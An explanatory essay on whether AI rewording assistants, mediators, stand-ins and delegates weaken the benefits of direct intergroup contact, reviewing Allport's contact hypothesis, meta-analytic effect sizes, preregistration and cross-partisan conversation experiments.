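# Does AI-Mediated Communication Weaken the Benefits of Direct Contact Between Opposing Groups?

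## Contact between opposing groups, and the ways AI can come between them

Intergroup contact means interaction between members of different social groups. Social psychologists have studied it as a way to reduce prejudice since shortly after the Second World War, at first mostly between black and white Americans and later between many other groups, including supporters of opposing political parties. Much of this interaction now happens in writing online. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reword one side's messages to the other, summarise both sides, or play the part of one side. It is an open question whether these exchanges have the same benefits as direct contact.

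In this invented exchange, two strangers, Dana and Cole, argue about gun control in a chat window. Cole writes that background checks punish honest owners while criminals buy their guns elsewhere. Dana types, "That's such a lazy excuse. Kids are dying and you people whine about paperwork." Before Dana sends the message, an AI assistant suggests a replacement: "It sounds like you feel these checks burden people who already follow the law, and I can see why that bothers you. I still think they're worth it if they keep a gun out of one school." Dana accepts, and Cole sees only the replacement.

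Both versions of Dana's message support background checks. The second restates Cole's point, acknowledges that he has a reason for it and drops the insult, so Cole may well answer more calmly. But he never learns that Dana is furious, and he credits her with patience that came from a program. Dana still reads Cole's words exactly as he typed them. How much this matters depends on what contact does for people.

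### Allport's hypothesis

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the contact hypothesis its best-known form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). In a passage reproduced in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*, he proposed that "equal status contact between majority and minority groups" may reduce prejudice when the groups pursue common goals, and that the effect grows when law, custom or local atmosphere supports the contact. Later writers drew four conditions from this, and Pettigrew's *Intergroup Contact Theory* (1998) explains each one.

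Equal status requires members of both groups to expect and perceive that they are equals within the classroom or the ship's crew, even if the groups are unequal outside it. Common goals are aims that both groups share, as when a racially mixed sports team wants to win and needs all its players to do it. Cooperation means that the groups depend on each other to reach the goal and do not compete. Teachers who use the "jigsaw classroom" arrange this by giving each pupil one piece of the lesson that the others need. Institutional support means that an authority, a law or a custom approves of the contact, so people who mix need not fear their own side's disapproval.

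Allport never held that contact works by itself, though Pettigrew complains that people still misread him this way. One of the early studies behind the hypothesis followed white students from the northern United States at a college in Alabama, where all four of Allport's conditions were missing. On average, their prejudice against black people grew with each year they spent there. Other researchers kept adding conditions, such as a common language, voluntary participation and a prosperous economy. Pettigrew objects that a long enough list would exclude nearly every real encounter, and that many of the conditions help but aren't necessary. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) treats even Allport's original four as helpful but not strictly necessary.

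Dana and Cole's chat only partly meets Allport's conditions. They have roughly equal status, at least until only one of them has an assistant. They share no obvious goal and are closer to competing than cooperating. If a university invited them to talk, the meeting has some institutional support. A comparison of this chat with and without AI therefore starts from a weaker form of contact than Allport had in mind.

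Better attitudes toward the person met may also fail to spread to that person's whole group, a step called generalization. Cole may come away thinking that Dana is unusually reasonable for someone who wants gun control, and so like her more without thinking better of her side. Pettigrew distinguishes this step from two others, in which the change carries over to new situations or extends to groups that took no part.

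### Three routes from contact to lower prejudice

Allport's conditions predict when contact will help but don't explain how. Pettigrew and Tropp's *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008) examines the three most-tested explanations.

The oldest explanation of how contact helps is that people learn about the outgroup, the group they see as the other side. In the mid-twentieth century, the Human Relations Movement in the United States held "Brotherhood Dinners" each February, on the theory that people who sat down together would discover how alike they were. In the gun-control case, Cole might learn that someone who wants background checks does not want to confiscate his rifles.

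A second way contact helps is by reducing intergroup anxiety, the unease people feel at the prospect of dealing with outgroup members, often because they expect to be judged. Walter and Cookie Stephan drew attention to it in 1985. Hata and colleagues point out that anxious people tend to notice whatever fits their stereotype and discount the rest. Their anxiety can therefore spoil an encounter that might have relieved it. A meeting that goes tolerably well makes the next one less daunting.

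The third possible route is empathy, which in this literature includes perspective taking, the effort to see a matter as the other person sees it. Close contact, especially friendship, may lead someone to care about an outgroup member's troubles, and that concern can then extend to the group. To test each of the three routes, Pettigrew and Tropp look for two links. Contact has to be associated with a change in the supposed cause (more knowledge, for example), and that change has to be associated with lower prejudice even when the amount of contact is held constant.

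Pettigrew's earlier account also includes changed behaviour. A new situation obliges people to act civilly towards the other group, and they then revise their attitudes to match their behaviour. He adds ingroup reappraisal, in which the habits of one's own group may look less like the only sensible ones after time among other people. An AI system could plausibly teach people about an outgroup with none of its members present. It is less clear what would happen to anxiety about being judged when no person is judging, or whether people would revise their attitudes when a program has acted civilly for them.

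### How researchers measure hostility

Much of the research on AI and contact concerns American political parties, and its usual target is affective polarization. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the dislike and distrust that ordinary partisans feel towards the other party's supporters. This differs from disagreement over policy. Two voters from opposing parties can hold similar views on taxes and still object to their children marrying each other, and in some settings affective polarization can grow while the policy gap shrinks.

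The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *Feeling Thermometers*, from the American National Election Studies (ANES), defines ratings above 50 degrees as favourable, ratings below 50 as unfavourable, and 50 as neither. A voter who gives her own party 75 and the other party 25 has an affective polarization of 75 − 25 = 50 degrees. Iyengar and colleagues report that the average gap in the ANES rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016.

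A difference score can be misleading. If the same voter's rating of her own party drops to 65, her score falls to 40 even though she feels no warmer towards her opponents. Something similar happened nationally between 2012 and 2016, when affective polarization fell because people cooled towards their own side. A study of contact should therefore report the rating of the other side separately.

It also matters whether a survey question names a party or its voters. According to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), the ANES questions refer to "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party". *Who Do You Loathe* argues that such questions capture feelings about parties and their leaders, and greatly exaggerate how much people dislike ordinary voters on the other side. Because contact is with ordinary voters, a conversation could improve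 Cole's view of people like Dana but barely change his rating of the Democratic Party.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert results into standardized effects, written as SD, *d* or σ. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In a hypothetical experiment, people who had a conversation across party lines rate the other side at 36 degrees on average and people who had none rate it at 30, with a standard deviation of 20. The effect is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the conversation group is warmer toward the other side than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

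Two such numbers may not be comparable, because studies differ in what they divide by. Some studies question the same people before and after a conversation and divide by the spread of their individual changes, which is often smaller than the spread of the ratings. If the changes have a spread of 12, the same six degrees become an effect of 0.5. Studies that only correlate contact with prejudice report a coefficient *r*, and an *r* of 0.20 corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.4 when the two groups are of equal size.

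Contact can have benefits other than warmth. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the respect and hearing one wants for oneself. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". They also answered separate questions about whether they felt heard and understood by their chat partner. Those answers concern one stranger in one chat, so they could improve without any change in reciprocity, which concerns opponents in general.

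### Four degrees of AI intervention

Hancock, Naaman and Levy's 2020 paper *AI-Mediated Communication* defines the term as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that person's goals. This includes both spelling correctors and programs that write entire messages. The paper classifies such systems partly by magnitude (how much the AI changes), autonomy (how far it acts without the sender's supervision) and role (whether it works for the sender or the receiver). Dana's assistant changes a great deal, works for the sender and has little autonomy, because Dana has to approve each message.

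The definition of AI-mediated communication excludes algorithms that only rank posts, such as Facebook's news feed, and assistants like Siri that represent nobody. It also excludes a chatbot that plays a Republican in a conversation with a Democrat, since no Republican is communicating. Such chatbots still matter for contact between the groups, because people may talk to them instead of talking to Republicans.

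Dana's case is an example of AI rewording, in which an AI suggests or makes changes to a message that one person writes to another. The invented exchange copies the design of a study by Argyle and colleagues, who paired strangers with opposing views on gun policy. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The assistant intercepted that person's first message longer than four words and then one on every other turn. It offered three alternatives, and the writer could send one, edit it or keep the original. The partner therefore reads words that the writer approved but may not have composed, while the writer reads the partner's own words.

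An AI mediator is a third party that steers an exchange or summarises the two sides' views. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the best-known example, the Habermas Machine (named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the procedure. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements of common ground, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A ranked-choice voting rule combines these predictions to pick the candidates that the members see. The members rank these candidates and write critiques of the winner, and the machine then drafts revised statements for another vote. Members never write to one another, and they see each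 other's views only as the machine has phrased them. Other mediators let participants talk directly. For example, Hata and colleagues mention an AI facilitator in live discussions between ethnic groups in Afghanistan.

An AI stand-in is a chatbot that plays or represents a member of the outgroup when no outgroup member is present. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to answer as a typical member of the participant's opposing party, without scripted positions. No member of that party wrote the answers or read the participant's replies. Hata and colleagues' chatbot speaks to Japanese students on behalf of Chinese students in Japan. Its statements are based on a discussion that Chinese students held beforehand, but those students never see the replies.

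An AI delegate speaks or negotiates for a person, who need not follow the exchange. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website they built, also called Habermolt, where an agent interviews its user and keeps a file on the user's views. The agent periodically joins debates it rates itself informed enough to enter, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed consensus statements. Users "need not be present, or even aware" while most of this happens. A weekly email shows each user one of the agent's recent actions, which the user can correct. Agents read what other agents wrote, but people may read it only later or not at all.

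As AI's role grows from rewording messages to communicating on a person's behalf, people read fewer words that come directly from someone on the other side. This ordering does not by itself show which uses are more harmful. An AI delegate still represents a real individual who can correct it, while an AI stand-in usually represents a type of person.

### What "weaken" can mean

AI weakens the benefits of contact if people gain less than they otherwise would have. The difficulty is that "otherwise" could mean three situations, and each needs a different comparison group.

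Studies can compare a conversation involving AI with the same conversation without it. The proper comparison group is similar people who discuss the same topic with the same kind of partner but no assistant, as in Argyle and colleagues' control chats. Other studies compare talking to an AI with having no conversation across the divide. Lira Luttges and colleagues compared one group that talked to an AI stand-in for an opponent with people who chatted with a bot about cats and dogs, and with people who played Space Invaders. Those controls can show whether talking to the stand-in works better than having no such conversation, but not whether it works as well as talking to a human opponent.

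Whether AI-mediated conversation appears to help or harm depends on the comparison. If, for example, average warmth towards the other side were 30 degrees after no conversation, 34 after a conversation through AI and 38 after direct conversation, warmth after the AI version would be four degrees higher than after no conversation but four degrees lower than after direct conversation. Some experiments use another baseline. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared their AI mediator with human mediators. This is a fair test of which mediator writes better statements, but it doesn't show whether the group would have done better talking among themselves.

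The remaining possibility is replacement, where people use the AI instead of having a conversation they would otherwise have had. With the same invented figures, direct talk is worth eight degrees and AI talk four. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would talk directly if no AI existed, and that once it arrives only 10 do. The 30 lost conversations cost 240 degrees in total. If 80 people now use the AI, they gain 320 and the population is better off. If only 50 use it, they gain 200 and the population is worse off, even though every user of the AI feels warmer than after no conversation. The AI does net harm when the people it draws away from direct talk lose more than all its users gain. (This assumes that everyone benefits equally, which is doubtful, since those who would have talked anyway may differ from those who avoid it.)

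An experiment that randomly assigns people to conversations cannot detect whether AI replaces direct contact, because participants don't choose whom to talk to. Researchers would have to give some people access to the AI, leave others without it, and count how many direct conversations each group has afterwards. Hata and colleagues intend their chatbot as preparation for direct contact, so if it works, people with access should have more of these conversations. Lira Luttges and colleagues came closer to testing this in one study. After a chat with a stand-in or with the cats-and-dogs bot, participants chose between three minutes with a real member of the other party and three minutes of reflection on their own death, and then had to do what they had chosen. This measures readiness for one short conversation a few minutes later, but not whom people talk to over a year.

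## What meta-analyses and field experiments show about direct contact

How much AI could weaken the benefits of direct contact depends on how large those benefits are. Researchers usually estimate them by meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one average, and the estimates have shrunk as methods have become stricter. The accepted estimate was about 0.4 standard deviations twenty years ago, and the strictest recent one is 0.08.

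### The shrinking estimate

In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) pooled 515 studies with 713 independent samples. They concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, that the improvement usually extends to the whole outgroup, and that Allport's conditions strengthen the effect but aren't essential. The more rigorous studies found larger effects, so weak methods did not seem to explain the result.

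Few of the 515 studies were experiments, however. Most compared people who had more contact to those who had less. If a survey finds that Germans with Turkish friends think better of Turks than other Germans do, the friendships may have improved their opinion, or people who already thought well of Turks may have been more willing to make Turkish friends. Pettigrew and Tropp ran several tests and judged that this self-selection did not explain their result, but the surest way to rule it out is to assign contact at random.

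*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) describes a 2019 meta-analysis in which Paluck and colleagues kept only experiments. They found 27 that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. In one, a South African university assigned roommates at random, and white students who got a black roommate became less prejudiced on a test of unconscious associations. The average effect across the 27 was 0.39, almost the same as before. But the least precise studies reported the largest effects, and the average was only 0.016 in the three experiments with an analysis plan published in advance.

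Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, searched again and found 61 papers that assigned in-person contact at random, with more than 30,000 participants. Their average effect is 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37), and very few report significant harm from contact. Here too, the more precise studies found smaller effects, and suspiciously many results fall just past the threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for these patterns lowers the average, but it stays clearly above zero. The average is 0.15 when Clochard includes only registered experiments.

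Lowe used the strictest criteria, including only experiments registered in public databases and counting only the outcomes named in advance as primary. This left 41 experiments with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. In the 25 that isolate the effect of contact, for example by comparing mixed sports teams with single-group teams, the average effect is 0.08. That is equivalent to the share of people who would accept a neighbour from the other group rising from 50 to 54 per cent. Where contact was combined with something else, such as job training, and the comparison group received nothing, the average is 0.13.

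| Meta-analysis | What it pools | Average effect (SD) | Registered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly not experiments | 0.43 | none |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 (three experiments) |
| Clochard | 61 papers with in-person experiments | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Lowe | 41 registered experiments, in person and online | none | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for contact in a package |

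### Why preregistration changes the answer

Preregistering a study means posting its design and main outcomes in a public registry before running it. This doesn't change the contact itself, so some arithmetic helps show why it should lower the estimated effect so much.

Suppose the true effect of contact is 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom have contact. Chance will typically move a team's result by about 0.2 in either direction, and about one team in fourteen will get a result of at least 0.39, the approximate threshold for statistical significance. If only those teams publish, the published average will be about 0.48, nearly five times the true effect. If each team tests 2,000 people instead, the threshold falls to about 0.09, about three in five teams reach it, and the published average is about 0.13. This would explain why small studies of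 contact report big effects. Researchers call this the file drawer problem because the other results go unpublished.

Selection can also happen within a study. A team that measures ten attitudes can build its paper around the two that changed, or try several statistical models and report the one with the most favorable result. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers who have seen the data can easily decide that those two attitudes were the interesting ones all along.

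Lowe reduced both kinds of selection by starting from the registries. He screened 2,483 registrations, found 53 eligible experiments and traced results for 41, whether or not they were published in a journal. On average, the papers reported 92 per cent of their registered main outcomes. In this set, less precise studies do not report larger effects, and results do not cluster just past the significance threshold.

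The 0.08 estimate also has weaknesses. Twelve eligible experiments have no traceable results. The 41 experiments differ from older studies in more than documentation. About half took place in the Global South, the median contact lasted one hour, and none concerns race relations in the United States, where the hypothesis began. Coding choices also affect the estimates. For 13 studies that appear in both his review and an earlier version of Clochard's paper, Lowe's rules gave an average of 0.04, compared with Clochard's 0.12. Clochard counts all the main outcomes that a paper reports and combines tests of contact alone with tests of contact as part of a package, which may account for much of the gap between his 0.15 and Lowe's 0.08.

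Results also vary a good deal around the average. Lowe predicts that the effect of a new contact programme will fall between −0.2 and 0.35, with about a three in four chance of being positive.

When the average benefit of contact is small, any loss from AI is hard to detect. If contact has an effect of 0.08 and AI halves it, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group for the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.04 difference between AI-mediated and direct contact. If the effect is 0.3, they would need about 700 in each group to detect a halving. An experiment with a few hundred participants that finds no difference therefore shows only that AI does not eliminate a large benefit.

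### Warmer towards the person than the group

Attitudes to the outgroup as a whole make up 85 per cent of the effects in Lowe's average. To see whether the benefits of contact extend to the whole group, he looked at experiments that measured both these attitudes and dealings with people whom participants could have met through the programme. The effects on attitudes to the whole group were 0.14 to 0.2 smaller. He treats this result as suggestive because it rests on only six experiments with contact alone and six with contact as part of a package.

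In two experiments with sports leagues, contact changed behaviour more clearly within the sport than outside it. In Iraq, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims. But Mousa detected no change in whether they went to a mixed social event, visited a restaurant in Mosul or donated to a mixed charity. Lowe's own experiment assigned Indian men to cricket teams of one caste or several. Men from mixed teams chose about 50 per cent more players of other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends more with men of other castes outside their team, though this effect was weaker and did not reach beyond the village.

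Clochard finds that contact improves attitudes both to the people met and to their group, and counts this as successful generalization. The two results are compatible, since contact can improve attitudes to the group but improve attitudes to the people met more.

People may treat an outgroup member they like as an exception. They may also be sensibly reluctant to generalize, since one person is weak evidence about millions. If so, meeting more people should help. Lowe and co-authors tested this by having Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those with one partner formed more friendships and business ties. Only those with six partners revised their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour towards them.

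Psychologists disagree about whether people should notice group labels during contact. Some argue that contact spreads goodwill best when people forget the labels and deal with each other as individuals. Others argue that a person has to seem typical of their group, or what people learn about them won't change how they see the group. AI rewording could help or hinder the spread of goodwill, because polishing Dana's messages may make her easier to like but less recognisable as an ordinary supporter of gun control.

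### What good conditions add

In Lowe's sample, the 14 in-person experiments that satisfy all four of Allport's conditions have a slightly smaller average effect than the rest. Even among those with long contact, the average was about 0.05.

Some of these experiments involved intensive contact. In Hungary, researchers randomized seating charts in state schools, which put children from different ethnic groups side by side for several hundred hours. Among more than 2,000 pupils, they found no detectable effect on discrimination or friendship. The Norwegian army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where they held equal rank, worked on common tasks and had officers who enforced cooperation. Soldiers who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but their view of immigration's effect on the country did not improve.

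Experiments that vary one condition at a time give Allport's theory more support. In the Indian cricket leagues, playing on the same team as men of other castes improved relations, while playing against them seemed to do harm, though the estimate is imprecise. In Mexico, Greene and colleagues had people spend ten minutes online on a quiz and a discussion with a supporter of another party. They gave some pairs equal status by telling them that both partners' answers would count towards the reward, and told the others that only one partner's would. Both groups behaved more tolerantly straight afterwards, but the improvement lasted only among the equal-status pairs. Conditions may matter more for how long a benefit lasts than for how large it is at first, so an experiment that gives only one partner an AI assistant and measures attitudes within minutes could miss the harm from unequal status.

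Arkadev Ghosh's study of a factory in West Bengal, also in Lowe's review, found that contact can improve attitudes even where it lowers output. He randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim teams. The mixed teams produced less on assembly-line tasks that needed constant coordination, but kept pace on tasks that needed little. Hindus' attitudes to Muslims tended to improve only on the assembly-line tasks.

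It is hard to say how many studies meet Allport's conditions. Nearly all the papers in Clochard's collection claim to satisfy at least one. He had online participants rate each design from 0 to 100 on each condition, rated the designs himself and had ChatGPT do the same. On average, the online participants rated the designs about two-thirds of the way to meeting the conditions. Effects were larger where raters judged the encounter more positive and authorities' support stronger. Equal status made no clear difference, and designs with more of a common goal had smaller effects. Clochard suspects that researchers may write up studies without common goals only when the effects are large. Together, the characteristics he coded explain less than 30 per cent of the variation between results.

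What people say to each other may matter more than the fact that they have met. Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers door to door in Florida to talk about either transgender people or recycling. The conversations about transgender people, which asked residents to take a transgender person's perspective, raised tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4. Later experiments with the same method found effects about half as large. Some of the canvassers were transgender, and when Lowe reanalysed the data, he found that meeting one of them added 0.1 at the first follow-up and otherwise nothing. In a later experiment, canvassers who were immigrants did slightly worse than the others (−0.05). If the content of a conversation matters much more than the speaker's identity, an AI that changes the content could do considerable good or harm.

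In 2008, Pettigrew and Tropp compared three routes from contact to lower prejudice: greater knowledge of the other group, lower anxiety and greater empathy. According to *Investigating the Influence of Intergroup Contact in Virtual Reality on Empathy*, their 54 studies showed that all three account for part of the effect, but that anxiety and empathy account for more of it than knowledge does. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on how people feel during and after the encounter than on the facts they learn about the other side.

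### Contact through a screen without AI

In Lowe's data, online contact is the most consistent predictor of a large effect. Effects in the seven online experiments are about 0.25 larger than in the 34 in-person ones, after he adjusts for the length of the contact and the timing of the survey. In six of the seven, people exchanged only text messages. In a typical one, Rossiter and Carlson assigned some Americans to chat about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party, and others to write an essay about it alone. Three days later, animosity towards the other party was 0.36 lower among those who had chatted.

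Lowe offers several explanations. Typing to a stranger may cause less anxiety than sitting opposite one. Participants in online experiments may also pay closer attention to both the conversation and the questions afterwards. Finally, people in an artificial setting may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (an experimenter demand effect).

The type of group studied may also explain the difference. Only six of Lowe's 41 experiments concern political parties, and all six are online. It may be easier to warm a Democrat to Republicans than a Hungarian pupil to Roma classmates. The seventh online experiment concerns religion and also found strong effects, which is some evidence that the online format itself helps, but it is only one experiment. The comparison groups differ too. Rossiter and Carlson compared a chat with solitary writing, which is an easier test than comparing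 a mixed football team with an unmixed one.

Two meta-analyses cover only contact through technology, and neither confirms such a large advantage. *Allport meets internet* (Imperato, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) pooled 23 studies with 6,576 participants and found an average effect of 0.36. The experiments among them averaged 0.29. Surveys of people's ordinary online contact averaged 0.46, but less prejudiced people may have been more likely to seek out that contact. Text-only contact and contact that included photos, video or other media did not differ significantly. Cooperation did make a difference, with experiments that instructed participants to cooperate averaging 0.35 and the others 0.15.

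In the other, *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (2024), Pereira da Costa, Bierwiaczonek and Bianchi pooled 88 samples with 9,385 people. They defined digital contact more broadly, to include interacting with programmed game characters and occupying an outgroup member's body in a simulation. The average effect was 0.25. Communication between people through a computer had larger effects than such activities, and direct digital contact had larger effects than indirect forms. The game characters were far cruder than the chatbots that now play outgroup members, so communication between people may not have larger effects than contact with these chatbots.

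The online averages of 0.25 to 0.36 are close to the 0.29 that Clochard finds for in-person experiments when he includes the unregistered ones. On this evidence, online contact loses little of the benefit, but the averages come from different studies, with different people and different groups. According to *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, little research has systematically compared people's everyday online contact with their face-to-face contact, and most of the existing work examines pleasant online encounters in controlled settings. Lowe would like researchers to randomly assign people to meet online or in person.

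Nearly all the experiments with AI take place in text. If two strangers chat with an AI assistant's help and end up 0.3 warmer towards each other's side than people who had no conversation, an ordinary text chat could have produced the whole difference. Control chats without an assistant are therefore very important.

### Conversations between Democrats and Republicans

Cross-party conversations are the closest human counterpart to most of the AI studies. In *We Need to Talk* (2021), Levendusky and Stecula had ordinary Democrats and Republicans discuss politics together. This substantially reduced affective polarization compared with discussing politics with one's own side or discussing something apolitical, and the effect lasted at least a week. The mixed groups also read and discussed an article about how much the two parties' supporters have in common, so it is hard to say how much of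 the effect came from the conversation itself.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, made that complaint and designed a cleaner test. In their first study, they paired supporters of opposing parties for video calls of about 12 minutes and asked them to describe their perfect day. They told only some participants beforehand that their partner was from the other party. The experiment therefore measures the added effect of knowing that a conversation partner belongs to the other side.

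In Santoro and Broockman's experiment, people who knew their conversation partner belonged to the other party rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than people who didn't know (*d* = 0.34), a difference the researchers equate with more than two decades of rising polarization. They were also much more likely to think that the other side respected theirs (*d* = 0.45). Three months later, the difference in warmth had vanished (*d* = −0.02).

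Even when the warmth was greatest, the researchers found no reliable effect on any of nine outcomes that bear on democratic accountability, including support for cooperation between the parties in the legislature and refusal to vote for one's own candidate after he violates democratic norms. They had expected this, because people's feelings about a party's voters differ from their feelings about its politicians.

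A second study, with 338 people, varied the topic. Some pairs again described their perfect day, and again those who knew their partner's party became warmer (*d* = 0.41). Other pairs explained what they liked about their own party or what they disliked about the other one. Neither political topic had a statistically significant effect on warmth. People who had praised their own party also felt much less listened to (*d* = −0.67), but those who had criticised the other party attached more importance to talking across party lines (*d* = 0.37), perhaps because partisans readily admit some of their own party's faults.

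Dana and Cole's quarrel over gun control looks more like Santoro and Broockman's political conversations than their conversations about a perfect day. If the result for political conversations applied to them, talking without AI might produce little warmth for AI to reduce. But the experiment set a demanding baseline, because the comparison group also had a friendly chat with a supporter of the other party, without being told so. Rossiter and Carlson, who compared an election chat with writing alone, found a clear benefit. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* (2024), British voters who talked with a supporter of another party became 1.19 points more sympathetic to such people on an 11-point scale, compared with people still waiting for their turn (*d* = 0.43). The gain was smaller when the partners disagreed.

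Houghton, Cooney and Watts (2026), in *The Role of Topic Choice in Cross-Partisan Conversation*, tried to settle the argument about topic choice by running video conversations on many topics that varied in how political they were and how much the partners disagreed. An earlier version of the paper reported that some topics reduced affective polarization more than others, but that neither how political a topic was nor how much partners disagreed explained the difference. Results varied far more among conversations on the same topic than between topics. Participants' accounts suggested that listening, openness and trying to see the other's side helped. An AI assistant can imitate these habits on a person's behalf, so it matters whether the benefit comes from receiving such treatment or from giving it.

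All these studies depend on people who agree to talk. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first study, of whom 986 turned up and 478 managed to begin a conversation. The results leave out people who refuse to talk to the other side at all, who may be the very people an AI go-between would attract.

### How long the warmth lasts

The three-month fade is not unique to conversations. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies, including corrections of false beliefs about the other party, appeals for civility from party leaders and conversations with opponents. The treatments reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Rovine writes in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, a university account of the work, that three-quarters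 of the reduction was gone after one week.

The team then tried to make the effects larger or longer-lasting. In an experiment with 3,500 people, they gave several treatments in one sitting, and in another with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment as a booster. Neither approach made the reduction substantially larger or more durable. The researchers still consider interventions based on genuine dialogue the most effective available, though difficult to scale up. AI could plausibly make them easier to scale, but greater scale would be less useful than it seems if the effects of repeated treatments do not accumulate.

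Some studies, however, have found that the benefits of direct contact last at least a month. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, an account by a network of European universities, describes an experiment in which a cross-party conversation reduced affective polarization, and the reduction was still present three months later. Participants had expected such conversations to be uncomfortable but enjoyed them as much as conversations with their own side. In *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab?*, Lemmer and Wagner pooled evaluations of real-world contact programmes and found that improvements in ethnic attitudes persisted at least a month later. But they had only 25 comparisons from this later period, compared with 123 from shortly after the programmes ended, and they did not limit their analysis to registered experiments.

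These programmes often bring people together repeatedly, which may give them a chance to become friends. A 12-minute call gives them almost no such chance, and afterwards they go back to the same news, relatives and workmates. Most AI experiments also give people almost no chance to become friends, and they usually measure attitudes within minutes. If the benefit of a short direct conversation will be gone in a fortnight anyway, an AI that halves it on the day does little lasting damage. Losing the friendships that might have grown out of further meetings would be more serious.

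### When contact does harm

Experimenters usually arrange contact so that it goes well, but contact in everyday life can also go badly. A meta-analysis of 238 independent samples, totaling 152,985 people, found that positive contact was associated with lower prejudice and negative contact with higher prejudice. The association was significantly stronger for negative contact.

The researchers reason that people choose whether to repeat an experience. People return after a pleasant meeting, and later meetings, some of them less pleasant, moderate their first impression. If the first meeting is unpleasant, they stay away, so nothing corrects the impression. Prejudice may also cause part of the association, since prejudiced people may provoke more quarrels or remember them better.

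This asymmetry affects how much direct contact helps outside the laboratory. Suppose each good encounter improves someone's attitude by one point and each bad one worsens it by two. Seven good encounters and three bad ones would then produce a gain of 7 − 6 = 1 point. If two of the bad ones had been merely dull, the gain would be 7 − 2 = 5 points. With these invented figures, a filter that only softened insults would do more than one that made pleasant conversations slightly more pleasant. But if the filter also took half a point off each of the seven good encounters, the gain would fall from 5 points to 1.5.

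Well-organised contact can also have negative effects. Mousa and colleagues randomly assigned Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in Lebanon to mixed or separate classes in a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Ghosh, Lowe and colleagues ran summer camps in West Bengal and found that boys in teams with more members of the other religion were afterwards less willing to play with a stranger of that religion (−0.22). In both cases the negative effect came from the larger or more powerful group. One explanation is saturation, where people feel they have had enough contact for now. Lowe calls such findings rare, though his predictions imply that about a quarter of well-designed programmes will have negative effects.

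The other drawback of successful contact affects groups with less power. If a member of a mistreated minority gets on well with people from the majority, she may come to see their treatment of her group as less unjust and feel less need to protest. Psychologists call this an ironic effect because goodwill between the groups reduces the pressure to make them equal. Reimer and Sengupta pooled 98 studies of this effect in 2022 and found that disadvantaged people with more contact tend to be slightly less supportive of social change. This correlation does not establish that the contact came first.

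The ironic effect probably matters less between Democrats and Republicans, who take turns in power, than for a minority such as the Chinese students in Japan for whom Hata and colleagues built their chatbot. Measures of warmth cannot reveal it, because a minority can give the same answers on a feeling thermometer whether its grievances have been resolved or it has only stopped voicing them. The effect also does not seem to require the groups to meet. Shum and colleagues (2025) pooled eight unpublished studies of indirect contact, in which disadvantaged people knew of friendships between the groups or watched friendly encounters between them. In these studies too, more contact was associated with slightly less collective action.

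## Why AI mediation might weaken contact, and why it might not

Experiments on direct contact have not settled which parts of an encounter produce the benefits. An AI mediator removes some parts and leaves others, so there are several reasons to expect harm, though each has a serious reply. A polite message written by an assistant reveals little about the person who sends it. People who rely on an assistant get less practice at disagreeing. Mediation may also hide anger that the other side ought to know about, and an easy conversation with an AI may replace a difficult one with a person.

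### Civility as evidence of goodwill

Cole has to infer what Dana thinks of him from what she writes, and a civil message is good evidence only if people who despise him would be less likely to send one. Economists call this signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 account, a degree in a subject with no use at work can still show an employer that an applicant is able, because less able people would find the degree too hard to earn.

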